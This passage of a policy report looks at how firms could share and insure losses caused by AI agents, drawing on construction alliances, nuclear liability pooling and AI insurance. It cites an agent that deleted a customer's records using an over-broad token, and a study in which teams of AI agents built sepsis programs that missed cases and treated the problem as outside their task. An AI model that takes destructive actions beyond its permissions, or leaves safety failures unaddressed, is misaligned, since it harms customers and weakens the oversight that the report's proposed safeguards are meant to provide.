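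Sources disagree about whether safety affected the contractors' income. SCIRT's *Catalyst for life-saving change in safety* (2021) lists performance scores among its safety measures and states that teams with higher scores received more work. But *Construction sector performance measurement* (Horsfall, 2020) reports that SCIRT treated safety as non-negotiable and left it out of both work allocation and the shared pool. *Evaluating Alliance Non-cost Performance Measurement* (Beckman-Cross, 2016), a thesis based on SCIRT's internal documents and interviews with seven of its managers, also reports that safety had a weight of 0% in the overall score. The last two accounts are probably right because they draw on the alliance's own scoring rules.

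Even without injury payments, people gamed the other measures. Beckman-Cross found that managers concentrated on reporting many new ideas, whether or not other teams could use them, until SCIRT began to score quality instead. Another measure tracked how quickly teams answered formal requests for information, and some people stopped logging the requests and used private calls or emails. Horsfall reports that for a short time problems were not properly solved.

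The managers told Beckman-Cross that competition for work influenced contractors much more than the shared pool did. The pool paid out only at the end of a programme lasting more than five years, while winning a NZ$10 million project might quickly bring a contractor NZ$1 million in profit. The contractors also competed for scarce specialist subcontractors, which made it harder to use them where the programme needed them most.

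In a student research project, *SCIRT, The Construction Industry Health and Safety Leaders*, Gualter and Wilkins (2015) found that SCIRT's injury record was better than the business forum's benchmark, which they assumed represented New Zealand's construction industry. They also found that injuries fell as near-miss reports rose, and concluded that the reporting had helped. It may have, but crews could also have become both safer and more willing to report as the programme went on. The audits that Horsfall describes covered the scored measures, which for safety were the quality of safety audits and how often crews hit buried pipes and cables, not the number of injuries.

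The contract was also only one of several influences on safety in Christchurch. More than 340 organisations signed a safety charter for the rebuild. *Rebuilding Canterbury safely*, by New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, reports on a government programme for the whole rebuild that had recorded no deaths since its launch in 2013. A fair test of the contract's effect would compare SCIRT with other Christchurch builders who faced the same safety campaign under ordinary contracts.

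The eight2O alliance between Thames Water and firms such as Skanska and Costain began construction in April 2015. The partners shared efficiency savings and losses. The trade journalist Nick Warburton reports that injury rates on large programmes usually peak around the sixteenth month, but eight2O had no such peak. He also gives a rate of 0.08. It is unclear exactly what this measures, because he calls it a lost-time injury rate but compares it with injuries that kept people off work for more than three days.

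That rate also represents very few injuries. Even if all 6,000 people who had joined the programme had worked full-time for all 16 months, there would have been only about 13, so a handful of missing reports would noticeably change the rate. Thames Water's head of safety credited the contract for the low rate. But the company had also brought in psychologists to interview the bidders' senior staff, watched the bidders at work on their sites and tested mixed teams in a two-day workshop. It may have chosen unusually careful people, who would have had few injuries under another contract too.

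### Fourteen papers

Better evidence was scarce in September 2020. *On occupational safety management in construction alliance projects* (Salomäki, Reiman and Haapasalo, 2022) reports a search that month of three large research databases, which found 381 different articles. Only 14 discussed workers' safety in alliances. Several of these merely named safety as a goal or recommended considering it when choosing partners, without testing whether this reduced injuries. Two of the 14 appear to be the Barwon studies, although the review places that alliance in Western Australia.

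Salomäki and colleagues added eight interviews with managers from two alliances building tram lines in Helsinki and Tampere. One manager said that an alliance allowed much more discussion of safety with the owner than a traditional contract, under which there was only "stick". But the partners had not extended this approach to everyone on site. Another manager thought the partners could take safety into account much better when hiring subcontractors, and a third wanted penalty clauses for those who worked unsafely.

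## Who pays when a loss exceeds the shared pool

A shared pool can absorb losses only up to the profit that firms have put into it, which is about a tenth of the target cost on a typical IPD project. Losses caused by an AI agent could exceed the pool by much more. The profit that Anthropic, Cursor and Railway made from a customer like PocketOS would probably not have covered the losses from one weekend of failed car rentals. In some industries the owner has paid the rest, and in others an insurer or all the firms in the industry together have paid it.

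### The owner pays: Heathrow Terminal 5

BAA, the company that owned London's Heathrow Airport, began building the airport's fifth terminal in 2002, with about 60 main suppliers. *Governance Processes, Employee Voice and Performance Outcomes in the Construction of Heathrow* (Deakin and Koukiadaki, 2008) cites an official estimate that such a project would normally have finished 18 to 24 months late and £1 billion over budget, and that six people would have died.

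BAA could not afford that, because it was a listed company and a regulator capped what it could charge airlines. Passing the risk to suppliers had not worked well elsewhere. At Wembley Stadium and on an extension of London's Jubilee line, legal costs made up a large part of the overruns, and many suppliers that had to absorb the cost of delays went bankrupt.

The contract for Heathrow Terminal 5, known as the T5 agreement, stated that "BAA holds all the risk associated with the development," according to Ingenia's *Terminal 5*. GI Hub's *Heathrow Terminal 5* reports that BAA paid suppliers their actual costs plus a fixed fee for overheads and profit. Suppliers could earn more for exceptional work, but BAA was ultimately responsible for overruns. Each team had a small reserve for surprises, and any money it didn't spend became available to another team. In return for taking the risk, BAA could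 set quality standards, monitor suppliers and their subcontractors, and step in directly when necessary.

BAA also bought one insurance policy for the whole project, paying a single premium for the benefit of all the suppliers (*We explain how the celebrated T5 agreement works*, Building magazine). The policy covered property damage, injury, death and claims over faulty professional work such as design. With separate policies, each firm's insurer has a reason to argue that another firm caused the damage. Insurance Times reported that the insurer Zurich also lent BAA two engineers to advise on risk.

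Construction went well by most measures. Deakin and Koukiadaki put the cost at £4.3 billion, on budget. Two people died instead of the expected six, and reportable injuries were about a third of the industry average. If six was the right expectation, luck alone would produce two deaths or fewer about 6% of the time, so the injury rate is better evidence of safety. But that figure comes from a book by Sharon Doherty, who worked on the project for BAA. Davis (2015), a construction lawyer, says people judged the project a success largely because subcontractors made no claims.

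BAA's approach to employment may explain some of the safety record. It pressed suppliers to employ workers directly instead of through agencies, and unions helped run the mechanical and electrical work. Staff turnover among the main suppliers there was 5.4%, against 15% in the wider electrical trade. Workers who stay on a site long enough to learn its dangers are probably injured less often, whatever the form of contract.

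### The opening in March 2008

The baggage system broke down when the terminal opened on 27 March 2008. In the first days British Airways, the airline that used the terminal, cancelled more than 500 flights, and 23,000 bags missed their departures, according to Travel Weekly's *Terminal 5 opening a national embarassment say MPs*. Building reported that 28 of the 275 lifts were out of service on the first day.

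In the UK Parliament's *Heathrow Terminal 5* (2008), a committee of MPs blamed most of the problems on poor communication between BAA and British Airways, and on the airline's poor staff training and system testing. The MPs were astonished that the two companies thought of holding joint operations meetings only after things had gone wrong. The airline's chief executive, Willie Walsh, replied that unfinished building work had kept his staff from training properly. The MPs accepted part of this, noting that "for baggage, it was still a building site."

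The claim that the builders finished on time needs qualifying, because in Deakin and Koukiadaki's own timeline the mechanical and electrical work was not ready for use until February 2008, less than two months before the opening.

The T5 agreement did not cause British Airways' training problems, but it did nothing to prevent them. It bound BAA and its suppliers, and the airline was neither a supplier nor a member of the integrated team. BAA said it could not test the baggage system effectively before the opening because the system also depended on the airline's work. The conference paper *They think it's all over it is now Heathrow Terminal 5* (2009) attributes the failure to both companies trusting technology too much and neglecting the people who had to use it. OpenAI and HubSpot could make the same mistake if they tested a booking agent thoroughly together but left out the travel agency's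 staff.

An owner can carry the risk this way only if it has the money to cover the losses and the knowledge to supervise its suppliers, as BAA did. The travel agency has neither, and if it agreed to pay for everything above the pool, it would bear roughly the same risk as it already does under suppliers' standard terms.

### An insurer pays: Dudley College

Terminal 5 was one of the projects that inspired *integrated project insurance*, in which a single policy covers the whole team and pays for part of any cost overrun. Dudley College in the English Midlands was the first client to complete a building this way, a centre for teaching construction skills called Advance II. Constructing Excellence's *Insurance Backed Alliancing* describes the project in detail, although it is partly a sales document and the firm that owns the model helped to run the trial.

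The college had planned to wait until 2018 to save a reserve in case costs rose. With insurance against overruns, it could start sooner. In May 2015 the college and its designers, builder and specialist contractors signed an alliance contract in which they agreed not to blame or sue each other. They later set a target cost of just under £10 million, 6.5% below the most the college was willing to spend.

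The college and its partners would pay the first £390,000 of any overrun. Above that, they would pay 10% and the insurers 90%, until the team's share reached £590,000. These terms imply the following split:

| Overrun | College and partners pay | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| £180,000 (roughly what happened) | £180,000 | Nothing |
| £1 million | £451,000 | £549,000 |
| £2.39 million | £590,000 | £1.8 million |

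Constructing Excellence gives the insurers' maximum as £2 million, which doesn't quite match the 10% split. The college would presumably have paid for any overrun beyond the insurers' maximum.

The insurers would pay for cost overruns, whoever was at fault. This would avoid the conflict between waivers and liability insurance that David Hatem had warned of, and the team could admit mistakes without risking its insurance cover.

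The insurers wanted independent checks before they would accept the risk. A facilitator had to confirm that the partners were cooperating as agreed, and technical and financial assessors had to confirm that the plan and budget allowed for all foreseeable risks. The technical assessor, the Belgian company SECO, reviewed the design online as it developed. When the building was finished and SECO had approved it, a further 12 years of insurance against latent defects began. Unlike most profit pools, this cover gave somebody a financial interest in finding such defects before handover.

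The premium was high, at 4% of the project cost, or about £400,000, and it also paid for the checks and the latent defects insurance. The insurers had raised it by 1.5 percentage points because they had no earlier projects to go by. Negotiating the policy also delayed the project by about eight weeks.

The building cost 1.8% more than the target but less than the college's limit. The partners paid over 80% of the overrun, and most of them still made a profit. The work finished on 8 September 2017, 14 weeks after the original date, though the parties agreed that events justified an extension for ten of those weeks. The contract should have reduced the partners' pay for the other four, but the alliance's board softened the penalty after receiving advice that it was unenforceable. The college was very happy with the quality, and Constructing Excellence reports "remarkably few defects" at handover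 without giving a number.

Because the overrun never reached £390,000, the insurers paid nothing. The trial therefore showed that insurers were willing to sell this cover, but not how they would handle a large claim.

It also showed that people may hide bad news even when nobody can sue them. Constructing Excellence admits that the partners tended to accept changes that were bound to cause delays or extra costs, and were reluctant to tell the college about them before agreeing the target. They wanted to please the client and make the new model succeed. This also caused problems for the insurers, who had priced the policy on the partners' plan.

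The model does not appear to have spread far. In March 2018 the college announced that it would use the model again for a £26 million building, the only other project Constructing Excellence names. The insurance was then available for buildings costing between £10 million and £25 million, and its promoters hoped to extend it to buildings costing up to £100 million.

### Why insured firms may take less care

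Insurance can make people less careful, since someone else pays if things go wrong. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and a $30,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves $50,000 in expected losses, so it is worth taking. Whether a firm takes it depends on how much of the saving the firm would keep:

| The firm's position | Saving to the firm | Worth $30,000 to it? |
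|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay the whole loss | $50,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $400,000 to lose | $10,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Insured at a fixed premium, but pays 10% of any loss | $5,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that falls with the risk | $50,000 | Yes |

The usual remedy for moral hazard is to leave the firm with part of the loss, as the insurers did at Dudley. Here a 10% share is far too small to change the firm's decision. Lowering the premium as the risk falls works much better, but only if the insurer can check that the firm took the precaution.

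The second row matters most for a shared pool because a firm whose loss cannot exceed its profit share is in much the same position as a firm with few assets. Neither will spend enough to prevent a large loss. An insurer that covers the rest of the loss can correct this, since it has a financial reason to insist on precautions. If it does, buying insurance can make a firm more careful than it was before.

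Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce risk overall only if two conditions hold. First, the firms must have been too careless before they were insured, for example because they could not pay for the harm they might cause, were racing competitors, expected a government bailout or were overconfident. Second, the insurer must reduce the risk by more than the insurance increases it. It can inspect firms, refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards, charge riskier firms more or pay for safety research. How well this works depends on who buys the insurance, what kind of risk it covers, what kind of insurer sells it and how insurers compete.

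Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less with small losses and products that hurt their own buyers, since customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving. On that reasoning, insurance would do little to stop a booking agent from occasionally deleting a customer's record. But customers need to know which supplier was careless before they can punish it, and the accountability horizon often prevents them from finding out in AI supply chains.

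The evidence is mostly individual cases, and it is mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and inspected their customers. Others have underpriced risks to win business, settled for box-ticking, or encouraged customers to hide information. Cyber insurance is a worrying example of the last. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers, often from firms that insurers had recommended, discouraged investigators from writing full reports on security breaches because an opponent might obtain them in court. This could make it harder for the insured company to learn how the attackers got in.

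*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., 2026) gives two more encouraging examples. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it went on to test products and write safety standards. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists pooled old malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. Deaths fell sharply as better practices spread, although better monitoring equipment arrived at about the same time. Both safety gains came from sharing information about failures across many companies or hospitals, which an insurer is well placed to do because it handles claims from all of them.

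### What insurers cover for AI agents in 2026

Most insurance for AI agents is unintended. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, which they call *silent coverage*. The travel agency might have a cyber policy that pays to restore data after a hacking attack or a system failure. If its AI agent deletes the wrong customer's records using a permission the agency granted, there has been no hack and the system has worked as designed. The agency may not find out whether it is insured until it makes a claim.

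Insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty, mostly by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, under a definition wide enough to include systems that produce text or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it then had no plans to use its exclusions.

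A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. It can pay legal claims caused by an AI tool's mistakes if the tool performed worse than the insurer had expected. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell to 85% from the 95% the insurer had measured, but not if it had been 85% all along. The insurer can base its price on a known error rate, but the business still bears the cost of ordinary errors.

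Trout and colleagues propose explicit AI cover, with clear definitions and regular testing of the insured systems. They think large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared incident data and agreed on standards. Many of the contributors work for insurers, brokers or AI companies, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents, so they have an incentive to be optimistic.

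Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. The report therefore advises insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at an upstream model provider, which leaves a gap in coverage. The travel agency would be covered if it had set up its booking agent badly, but perhaps not if OpenAI had released a faulty update. If both contributed, the agency and its insurer could end up arguing about fault, which a shared-risk contract is meant to avoid.

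### An industry pays: American nuclear power

No single insurer would accept the full cost of a nuclear disaster, so the American nuclear industry shares it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, the money comes in layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every reactor in the country contributes, up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year.
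3. If that runs out, Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

Operators pay the contributions in the second layer, called *retrospective premiums*, only after an accident. Premiums from about 95 reactors could raise $15 billion. If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and operators would pay the other $2.5 billion, or about $26 million per reactor, over two years.

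The operator's cover also protects its suppliers. A victim does not have to find out whether the operator or a valve maker was to blame. In the most serious accidents, the operator must give up most of the usual fault-based defences.

This arrangement gives every operator a financial interest in how the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the power companies, covers damage to their plants and has used those grades in setting premiums. American plants have since become much more reliable. But fear of another accident, which could have closed the whole industry, may have mattered more than the premiums, and the government's safety regulator also became stricter.

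The Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in payments, all from the first layer, and operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium. The scheme's upper layers, like the insurers' layer at Dudley, are therefore untested. The cap on liability also creates a kind of moral hazard, since operators don't pay for damage beyond about $16 billion. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

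### A mutual for AI developers

Trout and colleagues suggest something similar for the worst AI risks, such as a biological weapons attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system. Ordinary insurance would cover everyday losses, with large companies stacking several policies. For larger losses, the biggest AI developers might form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The government would cover any remaining losses.

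Government support might also be needed to keep other insurance available. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way.

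Trout's 2025 paper argues that a mutual is unlikely to form unless governments require developers to insure against catastrophes and stop each of them from setting up its own insurer. Trout prefers one specialised insurer for the few major developers. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to inspect each other. With only one insurer, no developer could switch to a rival with laxer rules.

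The nuclear model probably would not transfer easily. Power companies mostly serve different regions and can share safety lessons without helping a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let each other's engineers examine unreleased models. Their systems also change much faster than a reactor, so an inspection could be out of date within months.

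A mutual could also discourage openness. If reporting a near miss raised every member's premium, the members would all have a reason to keep it quiet, like alliance partners whose pay depended on injury rates. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents and set up an anonymous database for voluntary reports, modelled on NASA's for aviation. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA receive some protection from penalties, and a similar rule might help in a mutual.

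The small number of members is a bigger obstacle. About 95 reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but six AI developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to raise the same amount. The largest could probably afford it in a normal year. But the mutual would ask for the money just after an AI disaster, when customers and investors might be abandoning all six companies at once.

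## A shared-risk agreement for an AI agent, with numbers

A mutual would pay for disasters, but most losses from AI agents are probably closer in size to the one at PocketOS. The firms behind a single agent could share these smaller losses under one contract. The agreement in this section is hypothetical, and its figures are invented.

The deployer sells booking software to car rental firms and uses an agent to maintain its customers' records. It signs the agreement with its model provider, its tool provider and the resource owner, which is the hosting company that stores the records. The four parties set a yearly target of $50,000 for incident losses and any safeguards they agree to fund together. Incident losses include the cost of restoring data, the deployer's lost income and the compensation it pays to rental firms.

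In January the firms pay the $50,000 into a joint account, each according to its share. In December they get back whatever is left. If costs go over the target, they pay more, up to a combined $100,000, which is the profit they have put at risk.

| | Model provider | Tool provider | Hosting company | Deployer | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| Payment in January | $20,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
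| Profit at risk | $40,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Quiet year: actual cost $20,000 | Gains $12,000 | Gains $6,000 | Gains $4,500 | Gains $7,500 | Gain $30,000 |
| Bad year: actual cost $110,000 | Loses $24,000 | Loses $12,000 | Loses $9,000 | Loses $15,000 | Lose $60,000 |
| Disaster: actual cost $400,000 | Loses $40,000 | Loses $20,000 | Loses $15,000 | Loses $25,000 | Lose $100,000 |

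The gains and losses are relative to the January payments. In the quiet year, for example, the model provider gets back $12,000 of its $20,000.

In the disaster year the account and the pool cover $150,000, which leaves $250,000 unpaid. The deployer has waived its claims against the others, so unless the agreement provides otherwise, it will bear the unpaid amount too, bringing its total to $287,500 of the $400,000. The four firms therefore need to buy insurance for losses above $150,000 before they sign the waiver.

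Suppliers' standard terms leave nearly all such losses with the deployer. If a year's costs came to exactly $50,000, the agreement would shift $37,500 of that from the deployer to its three suppliers. The suppliers would want to recover that money through higher fees, so the deployer benefits only if the agreement reduces losses or if the deployer values a steadier bill.

A model provider might object to taking any share. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues that a language model only recommends an action, the software around it decides whether to carry it out, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. That rule is reasonable when the owner can see what it is accepting, but PocketOS didn't know what its token could do. Burgess concedes that tracing responsibility through many parties is more likely to end in a compromise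 than to find a single culprit.

### A safeguard the host would not buy alone

Suppose in March the four firms discover that one command can delete all the deployer's records. They now expect the year to cost $110,000. A 48-hour delay on every deletion would cost the hosting company $20,000 to build and would cut expected losses by $80,000.

If the hosting company pays the $20,000 for the delay itself, the year's expected cost falls to $30,000. The host can then expect to gain $3,000 from the pool instead of losing $9,000. That is an improvement of $12,000, which leaves it $8,000 worse off after paying for the delay. The other three firms pay nothing and are together $68,000 better off.

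If the joint account pays for the safeguard, the year's expected cost is $30,000 in losses plus $20,000 for the safeguard, which is exactly on target. The host gains $9,000 by building the delay, because it avoids its $9,000 loss. The model provider gains $24,000, the tool provider $12,000 and the deployer $15,000. Paying from a joint account worked as an answer to Holmström's free-rider problem for duct checks at Sutter. It has the same weakness here, since the host could bill $30,000 for $20,000 of work. A fixed quote, which the other firms can compare with an outside estimate, would limit that.

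This calculation holds only if the losses are small enough for the pool to cover. Suppose instead that each year the agent has a one in five chance of causing a $400,000 loss and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is still $80,000. Without the delay, the four firms get back $50,000 in four years out of five and lose $100,000 in the fifth, an average gain of $20,000 a year. With the delay, they get back $30,000 every year. The safeguard's net benefit is $60,000, but the firms gain only $10,000, of which the host gets $1,500. The other $50,000 goes to whoever covers losses above the pool.

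If the delay cost more than $30,000, the pool would lose money by funding it, even though the delay would prevent $80,000 of expected losses. The insurer would have to make up the difference by cutting its premium, or the deployer would have to pay the difference if the deployer had no insurance.

### The terms in plain words

The main clauses could read as follows:

1. Shared logs. The tool provider records every command the agent sends, with the model version and the permissions used. The hosting company records what each command changed. All four firms can read both records for two years, but may not use them to train models or to win customers.
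2. Incident reporting. A firm that learns of a loss, or of a fault that could cause one, tells the safety lead within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause. It sends a fuller account within 14 days. No firm may punish an employee or contractor for an honest report.
3. Joint investigation. The firms choose one outside investigator in advance and pay for the work from the joint account. Each firm must answer the investigator's questions, and may show its confidential material to the investigator alone.
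4. Safety lead. The firms name one person who can suspend the agent, reduce its permissions and spend up to $10,000 from the joint account on a safeguard without asking anyone. The agent restarts when the safety lead agrees, or when all four firms do.
5. Waiver of claims. The firms will not sue each other over losses the agent causes. The exceptions are deliberate harm, extreme carelessness, misuse of confidential information, and any fault that a firm knew about and did not report. People outside the agreement keep all their rights.
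6. Model updates. The model provider gives 30 days' notice of a new version and keeps the old one running in the meantime. The four firms test the new version together before the agent uses it. Urgent security fixes can take effect at once. If the error rate changes by more than an agreed amount, the firms reset the target.
7. Exit. Any firm may leave with 90 days' notice. It still pays its share of losses from earlier events that come to light within a year, and the account holds back half of every gain for that year. When a firm leaves, the others cancel its access to the records.

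The agreement also has to override the suppliers' ordinary terms. For example, Treude found that JetBrains, which sells coding tools, requires users to cover claims relating to their inputs to its AI and its outputs. A programmer could undo the waiver without realizing it by accepting such a clause while installing an update.

The logs matter most, because an investigation depends on the records. Mayer Brown advises companies to secure access to the agent's logs, its instructions, the model version and the test results, and to keep that access for some time after the contract ends. Firms can also protect the logs against tampering. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes signing each of an agent's actions and sending it to the user. The provider would also regularly publish a *hash* of the record, which is a short code computed from it. The hash does not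 reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later.

The two reporting deadlines follow a warning in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the firm also has to explain the cause by then. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also warns that a very broad definition of an incident would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. The four firms could require immediate reports only of deletions, payments and leaks of personal data, and have the tool provider list all other incidents once a month.

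Even with a deadline, the four firms are tempted to keep quiet, because every reported loss costs all of them money, as injuries did in the Australian alliances. If the agent causes the deployer a $10,000 loss, the deployer will report it, because it receives $10,000 from the account and its own share of the cost is only $2,500. But if the $10,000 loss falls on rental firms that haven't noticed it, all four signatories save money by saying nothing. An outsider therefore has to look for these losses, for instance by checking 200 randomly chosen changes each month against what the customer asked for.

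Excluding unreported faults from the waiver also gives firms a reason to report them. If the hosting company reported a dangerous delete command, it would keep its protection and the joint account would pay for the fix. If it hid the command, the others could sue it for the whole loss. However, a firm might avoid looking for faults so that it never "knew" about any. The outside checks and the investigator's power to ask questions would make this harder but not prevent it completely.

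### Why name a safety lead

An experiment with teams of AI agents offers an analogy. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

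With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw that it was missing sepsis cases, they often treated the problem as outside their task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help.

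In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what safety meant for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with permission to change any file, whoever had written it. A safety lead without the written definition worked well with three of the models but inconsistently with the other two.

All the agents ran on Claude models and shared one goal. They had no profits, lawyers or employers to protect, so the experiment can't show how four companies would behave. But the companies in the PocketOS case behaved similarly, each keeping to its own product. The experiment suggests giving the safety lead authority over every firm's part of the system and a written standard to apply, since a lead who can only call meetings would be more like the group chat.

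### Thousands of customers on standard terms

Negotiation could easily cost more than the agreement saves. If each firm's lawyers spent 40 hours on it at $500 an hour, the total bill would be $80,000, well over the yearly target. A model provider with thousands of business customers would not negotiate a separate agreement with each of them.

It could instead publish one standard agreement for each common type of agent, with the shares and clauses already filled in. Deployers would join by signing a short form, as trade contractors do on many IPD projects. They couldn't bargain over the terms, but most of them can't now. Safeguards are also more worthwhile when there are many customers. If the hosting company had two deployers on the same terms, a single delay on deletions would save it 15% of $160,000, or $24,000, so it would pay the $20,000 itself, without help from either pool.

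The model provider's greater worry would be one fault that affects every customer at once. Suppose it has signed 10,000 of these agreements, and each has a 2% chance per year of costing it the full $40,000. If the losses are independent, about 200 agreements will produce a loss in a typical year, and the provider can budget $8 million for them. If one faulty update would trigger all the losses together, the provider will pay nothing in most years and $400 million in about one year out of 50. The average annual loss is the same, but few finance directors would agree to the second risk.

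*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that adding customers does not remove a shared risk of this kind. It recommends a separate layer of cover for faulty model updates. The provider could also cap its total payments across all agreements at, say, $50 million a year. That might make it willing to sign, but deployers would have the least protection in the year when they all needed it.

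### No end date and no record of losses

The agent has no handover date, so the parties settle accounts each December and hold back half of the gains for another year. Settling every month would mostly reward luck, and settling much less often than once a year would weaken the incentive, as it did in Christchurch.

Even a year is short enough for luck to decide the result, as it could with injury rates. Suppose the agent causes an average of two incidents a year, each costing $25,000, which puts the average cost exactly on target. By chance alone, about one year in seven would have no incidents, and the firms would get all their money back. Another one in seven would have four or more, and the firms would lose at least $50,000 between them. They could average the results over three years, but that would combine several versions of the model.

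The target is also hard to set. Xu and colleagues point out that agents have no history of settled insurance claims for estimating losses. They argue that an insurer can price an agent's risk only if the agent has a defined role, meaning one type of task, limited permissions and comparable records of past work. A general-purpose agent has none of these, and the same model might do no harm in a test system but cause a catastrophe at a bank.

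In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, prices based only on the product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Accounting for the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions reduced the error to $569. But the researchers' own rules determined the losses, so the small error is weak evidence that the method would predict real losses. On 5,000 real coding tasks, their risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score could help somewhat in deciding which actions a person should review, but it is a poor basis for dividing $100,000.

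The four firms could begin with a trial period in which they share logs and investigate incidents but no money changes hands. At two serious incidents a year, a three-month trial would probably have none, so the firms would have to count smaller errors, such as wrong edits that someone corrected. They would also need an outside tester to propose the target, so that it isn't too easy to meet.

Testing model updates has the same problem. Mayer Brown notes that one successful test proves little, because an agent may act differently on the next attempt, and suggests measuring performance over an agreed set of tasks. But even an agent that completed 500 test tasks without a wrong deletion could still delete something wrongly in about one of every 170 real tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot foresee all the risks of a particular set of tools and permissions, and that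 risk management has to continue while the agent is in use. This agreement would therefore keep the delay on deletions even after a perfect test.

### Trade secrets and rival firms

A model provider won't show a customer how it trains its models, and a hosting company won't publish a list of its security weaknesses. Most investigations don't need either. To explain the PocketOS deletion, an investigator would have needed the agent's commands, the token's permissions and Railway's rules for deletion. When an investigation does need confidential material, the agreement relies on an outside investigator who can see it and report only the conclusion, for example that the model ignored an instruction that an earlier version had followed. The other parties would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence.

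Courts applying antitrust law are usually more suspicious of agreements between competitors than of agreements between buyers and sellers. These four firms mostly buy from and sell to each other, so antitrust law is a smaller obstacle for them. But their roles overlap, since Anthropic supplies the model behind many coding tools and also sells its own tool. It could learn from the logs what a rival's customers do, so the first clause bans using the logs to win customers. The firms should also keep prices and plans for other customers out of their meetings.

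The legal risk grows if several model providers compare incidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from collaborating. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information on attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

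American regulators have added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and not asking for views on a replacement until February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). They then extended the deadline for comments from April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

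Some people want Congress to legislate. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security risks, and senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Others think existing law is flexible enough, including the lawyer Evan Miller, who argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

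The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether rival AI companies should get special treatment if they agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. An agreement to share reports of failed deletions is much easier to defend than one to slow down, so rivals that want to compare incidents should probably ask for such a letter first.

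### Votes and vetoes

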